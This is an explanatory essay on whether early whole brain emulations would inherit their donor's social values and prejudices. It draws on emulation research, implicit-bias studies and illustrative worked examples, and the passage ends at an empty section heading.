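# Human Values and Prejudices in the First Uploaded Minds

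## What is an uploaded mind, and what counts as a prejudice?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Writers on the subject also call it an upload or an "em", and they call the original person the donor. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any account of what the first emulations would value, or which groups they would look down on, has to rely on theoretical arguments about emulations and psychological evidence about living people.

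Suppose a 58-year-old woman named Maureen, who runs recruitment at a hospital, has agreed to let a laboratory scan her brain.

### From a brain to a running copy

The laboratory would start by recording the activity of Maureen's neurons while she is alive. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), modellers can use such recordings to help set the numbers that govern how each neuron fires, and later check the finished model against them.

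The next step is to map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, then photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy reveals very little about the receptors, ion channels and chemical messengers that determine how strongly one cell drives another, so modellers have to get that information by other methods or infer it.

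The modellers then give each unit a small program. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which follows a single voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Incoming current I, acting through the cell's electrical resistance R, pushes the voltage V up. The first term lets V leak back towards its resting level, and the constant τ sets how fast. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. Nothing in this equation changes with experience. For a model to learn, the strengths of its connections must also change, which requires further rules for what neuroscientists call plasticity.

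Last, the model needs a body, physical or virtual. Signals from a camera or a virtual room go to its sensory neurons, and its motor output moves the limbs. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought that an upload without such a connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He expected the same of most early models that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Crude eyes and fingers might be enough for an upload that wrote novels or did mathematics.

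Nobody needs to understand how Maureen thinks to do this. Hanson compares uploading with porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing why it works, as long as they know its language. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole model should respond to the world much as the original brain did. A successful port would include Maureen's opinions, whether or not anyone could find them in the scan.

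*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) distinguishes an emulation, which copies the low-level functions that cause behaviour and so reproduces the outward behaviour, from a simulation, which copies only the outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. A model trained on Maureen's diary would pick up her style and stated views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The same problem arises with prejudice, because people seldom write down attitudes that they are ashamed of or have never noticed, and a diary model could only guess at those.

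An emulation can work by the right mechanism and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues say a model must include real connections, varied cell types, plasticity and chemical signalling, among other things, to count as an emulation, and they treat faithfulness as a separate measurement. Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches its donor's dispositions. Feygin and colleagues explicitly assume that it is perfect, and the 2025 report does not cover whether personality is preserved. So neither work offers evidence about how much of Maureen an emulation would preserve.

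### What software allows that flesh does not

Hanson expects that if emulation works, designers will add wiring that can cheaply read out the whole state of an emulated brain and write it back in. Most of the differences between Maureen and her emulation follow from that. An operator could save the state as a backup and load it into new hardware after an accident, send it down a communications line, or write it into a second machine while the first kept running. There would then be two Maureens, identical until their first separate experiences. All the copies descended from one donor make up a clan, and Hanson forecasts an economy in which clans take over whole professions.

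Saved states also make it possible to reset a running copy by replacing it with a fresh one from an earlier state. Everything the running copy had learnt since then would be lost, including any new friendship or grudge. An operator could also delete a copy outright, but only if the operator could find it. Hanson worries about piracy, in which one stolen copy becomes millions of illicit ones. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a donor could withdraw at all once the emulation was running as a separate individual.

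How fast an upload thinks would depend on its hardware. Hanson imagines uploads in bodies about seven millimetres tall, with minds and movements some 260 times faster than ours. At that pace, a copy of Maureen would live through about 260 years for each year of the original's life, and her attitudes could harden or change in that time.

### The technology in late 2026

The closest thing to an upload so far is a simulated fruit fly, though specialists dispute whether it counts as one. Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, claimed the upload on 8 March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Eon took the connectome of an adult fly, which the FlyWire consortium had completed in 2024, and modelled each of its roughly 140,000 neurons as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with some 50 million connections between them. It then had the model steer a virtual body. In the company's video,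 the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

Eon Systems published a technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Events in the virtual world activate known sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn", "go forward" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

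Critics pointed out that the body already had routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only chose among them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon concedes much of this in its technical account, which describes the activity in the fly's visual system as "somewhat decorative" and warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. Andregg's post also claims "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly but does not explain what Eon measured, and the technical account does not repeat the figure.

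The fly's missing memory matters more to a question about values than its borrowed legs. Andregg acknowledges that it cannot form long-term memories because its connections are fixed. Eon Systems adds that hormonal changes, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely absent. A Maureen built this way would keep whatever attitudes she had on the day of the scan, including her prejudices, and could not acquire new ones.

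Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes several tests for an upload, including whether the model carries an individual's memories or synaptic weights. The foundation considers a model without either to be generic. This test seems right for donors, since one donor's attitudes differ from another's only in such individual detail. Eon set its model's connection strengths by counting synapses, and it does not report checking whether anything that particular fly had learnt survived.

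Mapping is further along than modelling. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the map in *Cell* as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked.

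Only small parts of larger brains have been reconstructed. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely reconstructed piece that Zanichelli and colleagues found is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains around 16,000 identified cells, of which proofreaders had fully checked 104. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recording neural activity is even further behind. No laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail, and human recordings cover only tiny regions, in clinical settings.

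Costs have changed fast, which makes forecasting hard. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that proofreading a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the imaging. According to the 2025 report, AI tracing had brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of about a cubic millimetre. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute at MIT still expect a full mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades away".

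A short companion to the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, better software will shorten the wait less than one might hope, because researchers still have to slice and record the brains. These judgements come from a small, connected group. Philip Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report and worked on Eon's fly, and Andregg lists Hanson among the company's advisers.

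Some projects with similar names have different aims. Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The main method is functional MRI, which cannot pick out single neurons. By the definitions above, the result would be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

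### Social values

Feygin and colleagues take their definition of values from the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi: "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance", which guide people's lives. "Transsituational" means that the goal holds at work, at home and in the voting booth. Schwartz distinguishes ten types:

- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources.
- **Achievement:** success by society's standards.
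- **Hedonism:** pleasure for oneself.
- **Stimulation:** novelty and challenge.
- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action.
- **Universalism:** tolerance, and concern for all people and for nature.
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of people one knows.
- **Tradition:** respect for the customs of one's culture or religion.
- **Conformity:** restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules.
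- **Security:** safety and stability, for oneself and for society.

The order in which a person ranks the ten values characterises that person. Maureen, for example, puts universalism and benevolence at the top and tradition near the bottom. Social values are lasting priorities about how people should live and treat one another, so universalism, tradition and conformity clearly count, while hedonism mostly does not.

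A value isn't directed at a specific group. Maureen's universalism, for example, commits her to tolerance in general but doesn't determine how she responds to any particular group.

### Four things that people call prejudice

Take older workers. Whether Maureen is prejudiced against them depends on which of four things the question is about.

One is her reported attitude, which researchers measure by asking her, often with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Maureen rates older and younger workers 80 each. Explicit prejudice is a negative attitude that a person reports when asked, and she has none on this measure. The measure's weakness is that people may not answer candidly or may not know their own attitudes.

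Implicit bias is a preference that researchers infer from speed or errors on a task. The best-known tool is the implicit association test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Maureen sits at a keyboard and sorts faces and words with two keys as they appear on a screen. In one round the left key serves for young faces and pleasant words, and the right key for old faces and unpleasant words. In another round the faces swap sides, so that old faces share a key with pleasant words. (Half the participants get the rounds in the opposite order.) If she finds the first pairing easier she will be faster at it, and the score expresses the difference:

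D = (average time with old + pleasant − average time with young + pleasant) / SD

SD is the standard deviation of all her response times across both rounds. Suppose she averages 900 milliseconds when old is paired with pleasant and 780 when young is paired with pleasant, and her SD is 300. Her score is 120/300, or 0.4, a moderate preference for the young. A score of zero would mean no preference.

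The division also corrects for an emulation's speed. If a copy ran ten times faster, its response times would be a tenth as long, but its score would stay the same. Irregular delays between the model and its virtual fingers would still widen the spread and shrink the score.

The test has well-known limits with living people. It compares two groups, so the same score could come from liking the young or disliking the old. A person's score can change noticeably between sittings, and it only weakly predicts what that person will do. Psychologists also disagree over whether the test measures a person's own attitude or associations that anyone absorbs from their culture.

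A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like, and it need not be hostile. Researchers may measure one by asking people what share of a group has some trait. Maureen feels warmly towards older people, but she guesses that 70 percent of applicants over sixty would struggle with the hospital's new records software, against 20 percent of those under thirty. She also thinks older staff are more reliable. Both beliefs are strong stereotypes, and the second is flattering.

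A discriminatory act treats someone differently because of their group. The hospital makes Maureen score interviews on a fixed sheet, and older applicants get offers as often as younger ones with the same marks. She has no such sheet for choosing who goes on the software course, and she nearly always sends young people. Whether she appears to discriminate therefore depends on which decision one looks at. Unlike the other three, discriminatory acts depend on a situation as well as a mind. A scan could copy the dispositions behind Maureen's acts, but not the hospital's scoring sheet.

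Psychologists have studied all four, with different methods, and a finding about one often gets quoted as if it covered the rest.

| Kind of evidence | What people do in it | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Twin studies and long-running surveys | Answer questionnaires | Reported attitude, and social values |
| Experiments that give people a different virtual body | Often take an implicit association test | Implicit bias |
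| Studies of beliefs about groups | Rate or estimate how common a trait is | Stereotype |
| Experiments that sort strangers into arbitrary groups | Divide money or points between the groups | Discriminatory act |
| Field tests with matched job applications | Employers reply or stay silent | Discriminatory act |
| Trials of programmes to reduce prejudice | Mostly answer questionnaires, sometimes take an implicit test | Reported attitude, sometimes implicit bias |

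The four can change independently. If a week in an elderly virtual body lowered Maureen's test score from 0.4 to 0.1, that would not show that she would start sending sixty-year-olds on the software course.

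## Would a brain scan carry a person's values and prejudices into the copy?

Several writers on emulation expect the copy to start out with its donor's values and prejudices. The reasoning is short:

1. An emulation reproduces the dispositions that its donor's brain produces.
2. A person's values and prejudices are dispositions of that kind.
3. So the emulation starts with its donor's values and prejudices.

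A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. Maureen tends to pick young people for the software course, and she has this disposition even when she is asleep.

Feygin and colleagues state that the emulation will begin as an "exact replica of the original personality", including the donor's "internal value system". They assume this accuracy and give no reason to expect it.

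Hanson expects that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain exists, though it may be hard to find. His reasons are that each unit has a limited range of states and reacts only to its immediate surroundings, and that the brain as a whole stays stable when slightly disturbed. A brain assembled from such models would behave in the same general way as the original without matching it in every detail.

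The point about stability seems to me the important one for prejudice, or at least the one that a sceptic has to answer.

Maureen's belief that older people struggle with software has presumably survived decades of bad nights, head colds and glasses of wine, so it can't depend on the exact state of one synapse. But those disturbances are small, haphazard and temporary. An attitude that survived them could still be lost if a modeller leaves out a hormone, because the hormone would be missing everywhere in the copy, permanently.

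Values and prejudices are plausibly dispositions of the brain. People with injuries to particular brain regions score differently on tests of implicit bias, which suggests that those regions are involved in the bias. But what a person does also depends on their body and surroundings, which a brain scan doesn't capture.

The argument applies to more than hostility. Maureen's copy would also have her universalism, her positive stereotype that older staff are more reliable, and her habit of stopping to ask whether she is being fair.

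An engineer would have to find the prejudice to leave it out of the copy. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that nobody can yet, in general, decode what a pattern of neural firing means. Maureen's association between age and trouble with computers probably shares neurons and synapses with what she knows about computers and with her memories of particular colleagues, so it isn't stored separately where a scan could skip it. Uploading appeals to Hanson because it doesn't require understanding the brain at that level, but without that understanding the laboratory has to copy the whole brain or nothing. Whether someone could edit the copy afterwards is a separate question.

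### Why would anyone copy the faults?

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan argued in a blog post that most emulations would end up as docile slaves. A reader named Mark Bahner commented that he had told Hanson it made no sense to build a computer with the bad parts of a human mind, such as prejudice, greed and laziness. By Bahner's account, Hanson insisted that it wouldn't be an emulation without them. Bahner decided that emulations were "a bad deal" and predicted that purpose-built machines, such as computer-driven cars, would do the work instead.

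Bahner may well be right about the work, since software not copied from a brain does much more of it now than in 2016. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will build emulations in large numbers, but not a reason to think an emulation would be free of prejudice. Bahner and Hanson seem to agree on that point.

Some customers would also want the copy to keep the donor's faults. Zanichelli and colleagues list clinicians among the people interested in emulation, because a copied brain might let them try out psychiatric treatments quickly. A copy without the illness would be useless to them. Linssen and Koene expect a dyslexic donor's emulation to be dyslexic too, and they want laboratories to use test results to check that the emulation matches the donor, not to try to raise its scores. If Maureen were paying to outlive her body, she might object to a copy that was nicer than she is.

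Buyers could still choose whom to copy. Caplan expects employers to pick docile donors, and an employer could in principle pick tolerant ones.

### What would the scan leave out?

The weak point of the inheritance argument is the claim that the emulation reproduces the donor's dispositions. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include hormones, ion concentrations, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the rules by which connections change. Brains use hundreds of chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Most current models leave these signals out. Without recordings of a brain's activity, modellers have to infer the model's settings from the brain's structure, and many different settings would fit the same structure.

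People who hope to revive the dead by emulation face the same difficulty. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) notes that critics have faulted Kenneth Hayworth's influential proposal, which relies on electron microscopy, for leaving out molecular information. People also disagree widely about how much detail would be needed to preserve someone's identity.

Linssen and Koene note that reconstructions of a fruit fly larva's brain appear to have missed some synapses, the connections between neurons. Since neuroscientists think that synapses hold memories, similar gaps in a human scan could erase or distort some of the donor's memories. The effect on a prejudice is hard to predict. Suppose Maureen has a low opinion of older people's computer skills. She remembers a disastrous training week with three older colleagues, but also a 64-year-old who rebuilt the staff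 rota in an afternoon. If her copy lost the memory of the training week, its opinion might soften, or might stay the same without the memory that supported it. If it lost the memory of the rota, it would have one less reason to doubt the opinion.

Missing chemistry could cause more systematic errors. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. People with a common variant of the gene tend to have better working memory, so a modest difference in one chemical can affect mental performance. People also rely on the prefrontal cortex for self-control, so a model with the wrong dopamine levels might keep an old association intact but damage the ability to overrule it. No experiment on an emulation could confirm that today, but it is a reason not to assume that errors would simply make a copy blander.

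Hanson expects early models with serious faults to go mad, which an operator would notice, but a small change in attitude is much easier to miss. Linssen and Koene explain that modellers build and tune a model to meet particular targets, and nothing guarantees that it will perform well outside them. They propose a wide range of tests, including tests of social cognition, the donor's own memories, and the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A copy that had become slightly colder towards applicants over sixty could do well on all of these.

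The laboratory could add measures of prejudice to the set. Maureen would take the feeling thermometer and the implicit association test several times before the scan, because single scores are unreliable and the scan would destroy her brain, ruling out another baseline. The copy would take the same tests as soon as it was running. Linssen and Koene recommend prompt testing because they expect leaving a biological body to change a person's personality, desires and goals. If the laboratory waited a month, it couldn't tell a copying error from a reaction to being uploaded.

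More detailed emulations cost more to make and run, and Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell them in tiers of quality. If self-control depends on details that the cheaper tiers leave out, a cheap copy of Maureen might express more prejudice than an expensive one.

### Injured brains

Would errors weaken or strengthen a prejudice? The nearest evidence comes from living people with brain injuries, and it goes both ways.

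Forbes, Cameron and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying temporal and causal contributions of neural processes*, describe an earlier study by Gozzi and colleagues of 154 patients with penetrating head injuries who had taken a gender version of the implicit association test. Patients with more damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, showed stronger gender stereotypes. So did those with more damage near the front of the temporal lobe, an area involved in knowledge about social concepts. But patients with more damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, low on the outer side, showed weaker stereotypes. Comparisons with healthy volunteers showed the same pattern.

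The first direct evidence of this sort came from only seven patients, so the larger sample was a real improvement. The study is still one test of one stereotype, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact map of brain regions.

 

Forbes and colleagues analyzed the two halves of the gender test separately. In one half, the pairings match the stereotype (male names share a key with words for strength), and in the other they contradict it. Damage to the front of the temporal lobe, the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex was associated with worse performance on the matching pairings. Performance on the contradicting pairings was related to damage in the cingulate gyrus, in areas that help plan movement and in a similar part of the medial prefrontal cortex. The two sets of regions overlapped more than the researchers had expected.

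A change in the score is hard to interpret. The score is the difference in speed between the hard and easy halves of the test, so a patient can get a lower one just by becoming slower at the easy half. If Maureen scored 0.4 before the scan and her copy scored 0.2, the copy might have weaker associations, or it might have trouble with the pairings she found easy.

An injury is also a poor model of a bad scan. It destroys tissue in one place and leaves the rest of the brain to adapt, whereas a crude neuron model or a missing chemical would affect regions all over the brain at once. The injury studies support the idea that implicit bias depends on brain tissue, but we can't use them to predict which way a particular emulation would err.

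### Older people and self-control

Research on ageing gives more evidence of what happens when someone keeps their associations but loses some control over them. William von Hippel, Lisa Silver and Molly Lynch tested 36 people aged 18 to 25 and 35 people aged 65 to 95 for a study published in 2000. According to Ohio State University's *Older People Are More Prejudiced*, participants first read paragraphs aloud while trying to ignore distracting words in a different font. This measured inhibition, the ability to suppress unwanted information. The distracting words slowed the older group more.

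Some participants then read about a student athlete called Jamal, a name the researchers chose to suggest that he was African American. The others read about an honours student called John. Everyone saw the same answers, supposedly given by the student, about his interests and family, and the researchers told them to judge him on those answers alone. Older participants rated Jamal as less intelligent than younger participants did, but they rated John more favourably, so they weren't simply harsher on all students.

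Once the researchers took inhibition into account, the age gap in Jamal's ratings disappeared, and the age gap in resentment over supposed unfair advantages for Black people nearly did. Most of the gap remained for a blunter prejudice, the wish to keep away from minorities. Von Hippel attributed this to older participants having grown up in more prejudiced times. The older participants also showed a strong desire not to be prejudiced.

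The study was small. Because the sample was split between Jamal and John, only about 18 older people can have rated Jamal. Comparing young and old people also can't prove that weaker inhibition caused the lower ratings. But the researchers found the same link among the young participants alone, where age could hardly explain it.

Gonsalkorale, Sherman and Klauer (2009), in *Aging and prejudice*, had a much bigger sample: 15,752 White people aged 11 to 94 who took a race version of the implicit association test on a public website. Older people showed more bias. To find out why, the researchers used participants' correct and incorrect answers to estimate four things:

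- how often a biased association came to mind;
- how often the person worked out the correct key;
- how often the person overcame the association when it pointed to the wrong key;
- which way the person guessed when they had nothing else to go on.

The associations were no stronger in older people, and between some age groups they were weaker. But from their forties onwards, people became steadily less able to overcome them. Stewart, von Hippel and Radvansky (2009), in *Age, race, and implicit prejudice*, reached the same conclusion using a community sample and a different statistical method, and linked the loss of control to weaker inhibition.

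The website's visitors chose to take the test, and only 352 of them were over 70. Neither 2009 study measured what people say when asked, so upbringing may still explain some of the more overt prejudice, as von Hippel suggested. But the results on implicit bias agree across two methods and two samples, which makes them better evidence than the injury studies.

### A copy with weaker self-control

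Suppose Maureen is taking the age version of the test. In the model that Gonsalkorale and colleagues used, let A be the chance that a biased association comes to mind, D the chance that she works out the correct key, and O the chance that she overcomes the association when it would lead her to the wrong key.

When old faces share a key with pleasant words, her association points to the wrong key. It causes a mistake if she fails to work out the right one, which has probability A × (1 − D), or if she works it out but can't overcome the association, which has probability A × D × (1 − O). When old faces share a key with unpleasant words, the association points to the right key and does no harm. If her guesses are evenly split, mistakes from guessing are equally common in both rounds and cancel out. That leaves:

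extra mistakes in the harder round = A × (1 − D × O)

The table uses invented values, with D fixed at 0.9.

| Version of Maureen | A | O | Extra mistakes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, or a faithful copy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Copy with weaker self-control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11.0 |
| Copy with weaker associations | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Copy with both weaker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The copy with weaker self-control makes nearly three times as many extra mistakes as the original, although its associations are the same. Even the copy that has lost half its associations looks more biased than Maureen did. With self-control at 0.5, the associations would have to fall by about two-thirds, to 0.07, for the copy to look no more biased than the original.

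Suppose the copy with weaker self-control goes to work and reads an application from a 63-year-old. The thought about the records software comes up as it used to. Maureen would usually have caught herself and gone back to the applicant's experience, but the copy does so less often. When asked how it feels about older workers, it still says 80 out of 100, and it still ranks universalism and benevolence as its highest values. If someone showed it a list of its decisions, it might be as upset as Maureen would have been.

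On this account, a copy could give the same answers as its donor on every questionnaire about values and still treat people worse than the donor would. How much worse is unclear, because tests of implicit attitudes predict behaviour only weakly and the numbers here are made up.

Even a perfect scan would copy a decline in the donor's ability to overcome associations. Maureen is 58, and in the website data this ability was already declining by that age, so she may already have lost some of it.

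### A copy that cannot learn

Leaving out the brain's learning rules would have an odder effect. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models partly by whether they learn at all and whether that learning lasts for seconds, days or years. Eon's simulated fly is close to the bottom of that scale because its connections are fixed.

A copy of Maureen with fixed connections between its neurons might meet a 66-year-old who repairs the records software in front of it. During the meeting, the activity of its neurons might hold the new impression, and the copy might sincerely say that it had been wrong about older people. Once that activity faded, the impression would be gone. If asked the next morning how many applicants over sixty would struggle with the software, the copy would say 70 percent again. A copy whose learning lasted for days might keep its new opinion until the end of the week.

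If the copy could not learn, nobody could permanently talk it out of a prejudice or into a new one, and it would not hold a grudge against a stranger who insulted it. An operator who wanted predictable attitudes might like that, but the copy would also be unable to learn a new job. Hanson observes that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with others, so anyone hoping to employ emulations would want them to be able to learn.

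The laboratory could also get the learning rules slightly wrong. In a living brain, connections strengthen or weaken depending on activity. If the copy's connections strengthened normally but weakened too slowly, bad impressions might pile up and old ones might outlast the evidence against them. If they weakened too fast, the copy would lose both grudges and friendships. Neither fault would necessarily show up in a test on the first day. Linssen and Koene's advice to test immediately is sensible for catching copying errors, but the laboratory would also have to test later how the copy learns.

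### Imitations built from words

Some researchers already imitate people in software without scanning their brains, by giving a language model a description of someone and instructing it to act like that person. Park and colleagues did this in 2024 with interviews. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in dozens of countries. They placed each character on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Three language models, none of them among the most capable of 2026, then played the characters in nearly 4,000 conversations about subjects such as the retirement age. The researchers used another model to judge what values each character expressed.

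Only 32 to 45 percent of the characters expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, by the stricter of two standards. After that they changed very little: between 2 and 6 percent drifted, depending on the model. But the researchers measured drift from those first conversations, when many characters already had the wrong values, so the group still ended up with the wrong mix. About 20 percent of the characters should have been moderate on both scales, but only 7 to 13 percent were by the end. The share who were both traditional and concerned with survival rose from 10 percent to between 18 and 39 percent.

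This is weak evidence about emulations. Atif and colleagues suspect that the language models' own training overrode the descriptions, and removing the demographic details made two of the three models considerably more faithful to the assigned values. An emulation would have no description to follow and no general-purpose model underneath to override it. Its errors would come from missing synapses, chemistry and learning rules, which these characters never had. The study still suggests a check for any laboratory that had emulated many people. Before looking for drift, the laboratory could compare each copy with its own donor, and the spread of values among the copies with the spread among the donors.

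## How much would prejudice depend on the emulation's body and surroundings?

Even a perfect copy of Maureen might not act as she did. The argument that a copy inherits its donor's dispositions is only about the brain, but the copy would wake up with a different body in a different place. How much that would matter depends partly on whether implicit bias belongs mainly to people or to their situations, which psychologists still dispute.

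All the evidence comes from living people, and most of it concerns White people's attitudes to Black people. Applying it to Maureen's views on older workers is a further guess.

### Measuring the same people twice

Much of the dispute is about what happens when people take a test more than once. Suppose Maureen and four colleagues take the age version of the implicit association test twice, two months apart.

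| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Maureen | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dev | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rosa | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ann | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A test-retest correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. If x is a person's first score, y is the second, and x̄ and ȳ are the group's averages, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

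The result is 1 if everyone's relative position stays exactly the same, and about 0 if the first scores don't predict the second. Here it is 0.13/0.24, or 0.54. Maureen has dropped from the middle of the group to the bottom, although the group's average hasn't changed.

Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) ran two studies of people's attitudes to themselves, race and politics in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, and found an average correlation over time of 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for explicit ones. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study of racial attitudes with a wider gap. Over two months, the correlation was 0.44 for the implicit test and 0.88 for self-reported attitudes, though the average implicit score barely changed.

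A change that everyone shares doesn't affect a correlation. If all five colleagues' scores fell by 0.2 when the hospital moved to a new building, the correlation between their scores before and after the move would still be 1. Most people in such studies presumably also go back to the same homes and jobs between tests. So even with a correlation of 0.88, Maureen's stated opinions might change if she moved somewhere very different.

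### The bias of crowds

*The Bias of Crowds* (2017), by Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg, argues that situations influence implicit bias. On this account, an implicit test measures how easily a concept comes to mind at that moment, which depends partly on the person and partly on what their surroundings have just prompted.

Three findings about implicit bias are puzzling. One person's score varies a lot from week to week, but the average for a region or a campus is very stable. Young children show as much implicit bias as adults, which is odd if the bias is so unstable. Individual scores predict behaviour weakly, while regional averages correlate with large differences in outcomes such as police use of force. One proposed explanation is that children and adults share the same surroundings, which keep prompting the same associations. On this account, passing influences raise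 and lower individual scores but cancel out in the average.

In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) reanalysed a study of 18 college campuses and found a test-retest correlation of 0.25 for individual students but 0.72 for campus averages. When they shuffled the students into random groups, the correlation for group averages fell to about the level for individuals, so the campuses did differ. They suggest, for example, that a Confederate monument students pass on the way to class might bring the same associations to mind every day.

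Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, think measurement error explains the puzzles. On their view, each person has a level of bias that the test measures badly. Averaging many people's scores removes most of the error, and campuses differ if people with more bias happen to cluster on some of them.

They also found that average scores on a public test website were slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. This weekday pattern was stable, with a correlation of 0.95, so they suggested that Payne's reasoning would make bias a feature of weekdays. But the day of the week explained only 0.01 percent of the variation in individual scores, while a person's own earlier score explained 6 percent.

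Payne and colleagues reply that a tiny effect could still matter across a country of hundreds of millions. They compare bias to fear, which only individuals feel. If nearly everyone leaves a film frightened, it is still reasonable to call the film scary. They also say nobody disputes that people and contexts both have effects.

### What the averages mean for one mind

An invented breakdown of the campus scores shows why this matters for an emulation. Suppose 24 percent of the variation comes from lasting differences between students, 1 percent from differences between campuses, and 75 percent from things that change between one test and the next. The correlation for individuals is then 0.24 + 0.01, or 0.25. Averaging 200 students on each campus divides the personal and changeable parts by 200, but leaves the campus part whole:

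campus correlation = (0.01 + 0.24/200) / (0.01 + 0.24/200 + 0.75/200) ≈ 0.75

That is close to the real figure of 0.72, even though the campus accounts for only 1 percent of the variation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, moving from an average campus to one a standard deviation more biased would raise a student's expected score by 0.04. A government might care about a difference of that size across a whole population, but it would be hard to detect in a single copy of Maureen.

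The 75 percent is harder to interpret because it would include slips of the finger as well as the effects of whatever the student had just read and whoever was sitting nearby. Connor and Evers treat most of this as error. Payne and colleagues reply that what counts as error depends on what a researcher is trying to measure.

Psychologists can estimate part of the error by checking whether different parts of a test agree within one sitting. If a test has a reliability of 0.6 and people's biases have a true stability of 0.9, the observed correlation between sittings would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Error could therefore produce the figure that Gawronski and colleagues found. But their implicit and explicit measures were about equally consistent within a sitting, so this kind of error doesn't readily explain why the implicit ones were less stable over time.

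Other results favour Connor and Evers. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit attitude measures*, tested people's racial attitudes four times at two-week intervals and found that the attitudes looked more stable after a correction for inconsistency within each measure. Replication Index's *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019) reanalyses the same data and finds stable attitudes with no sign of contextual influence. It also concludes that the implicit tests don't measure anything different from explicit prejudice, which would make much of the dispute moot.

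Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, combined six datasets covering 2,036 people who had taken the race test twice. They used two models, including the one Gonsalkorale and colleagues used to study ageing. The processes that help people answer accurately were fairly stable, but the associations were not. The researchers concluded that the associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure. Maureen would therefore probably keep her skill at finding the right key in a new setting, but it is unclear whether her associations would stay the same.

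### A mind without a heartbeat

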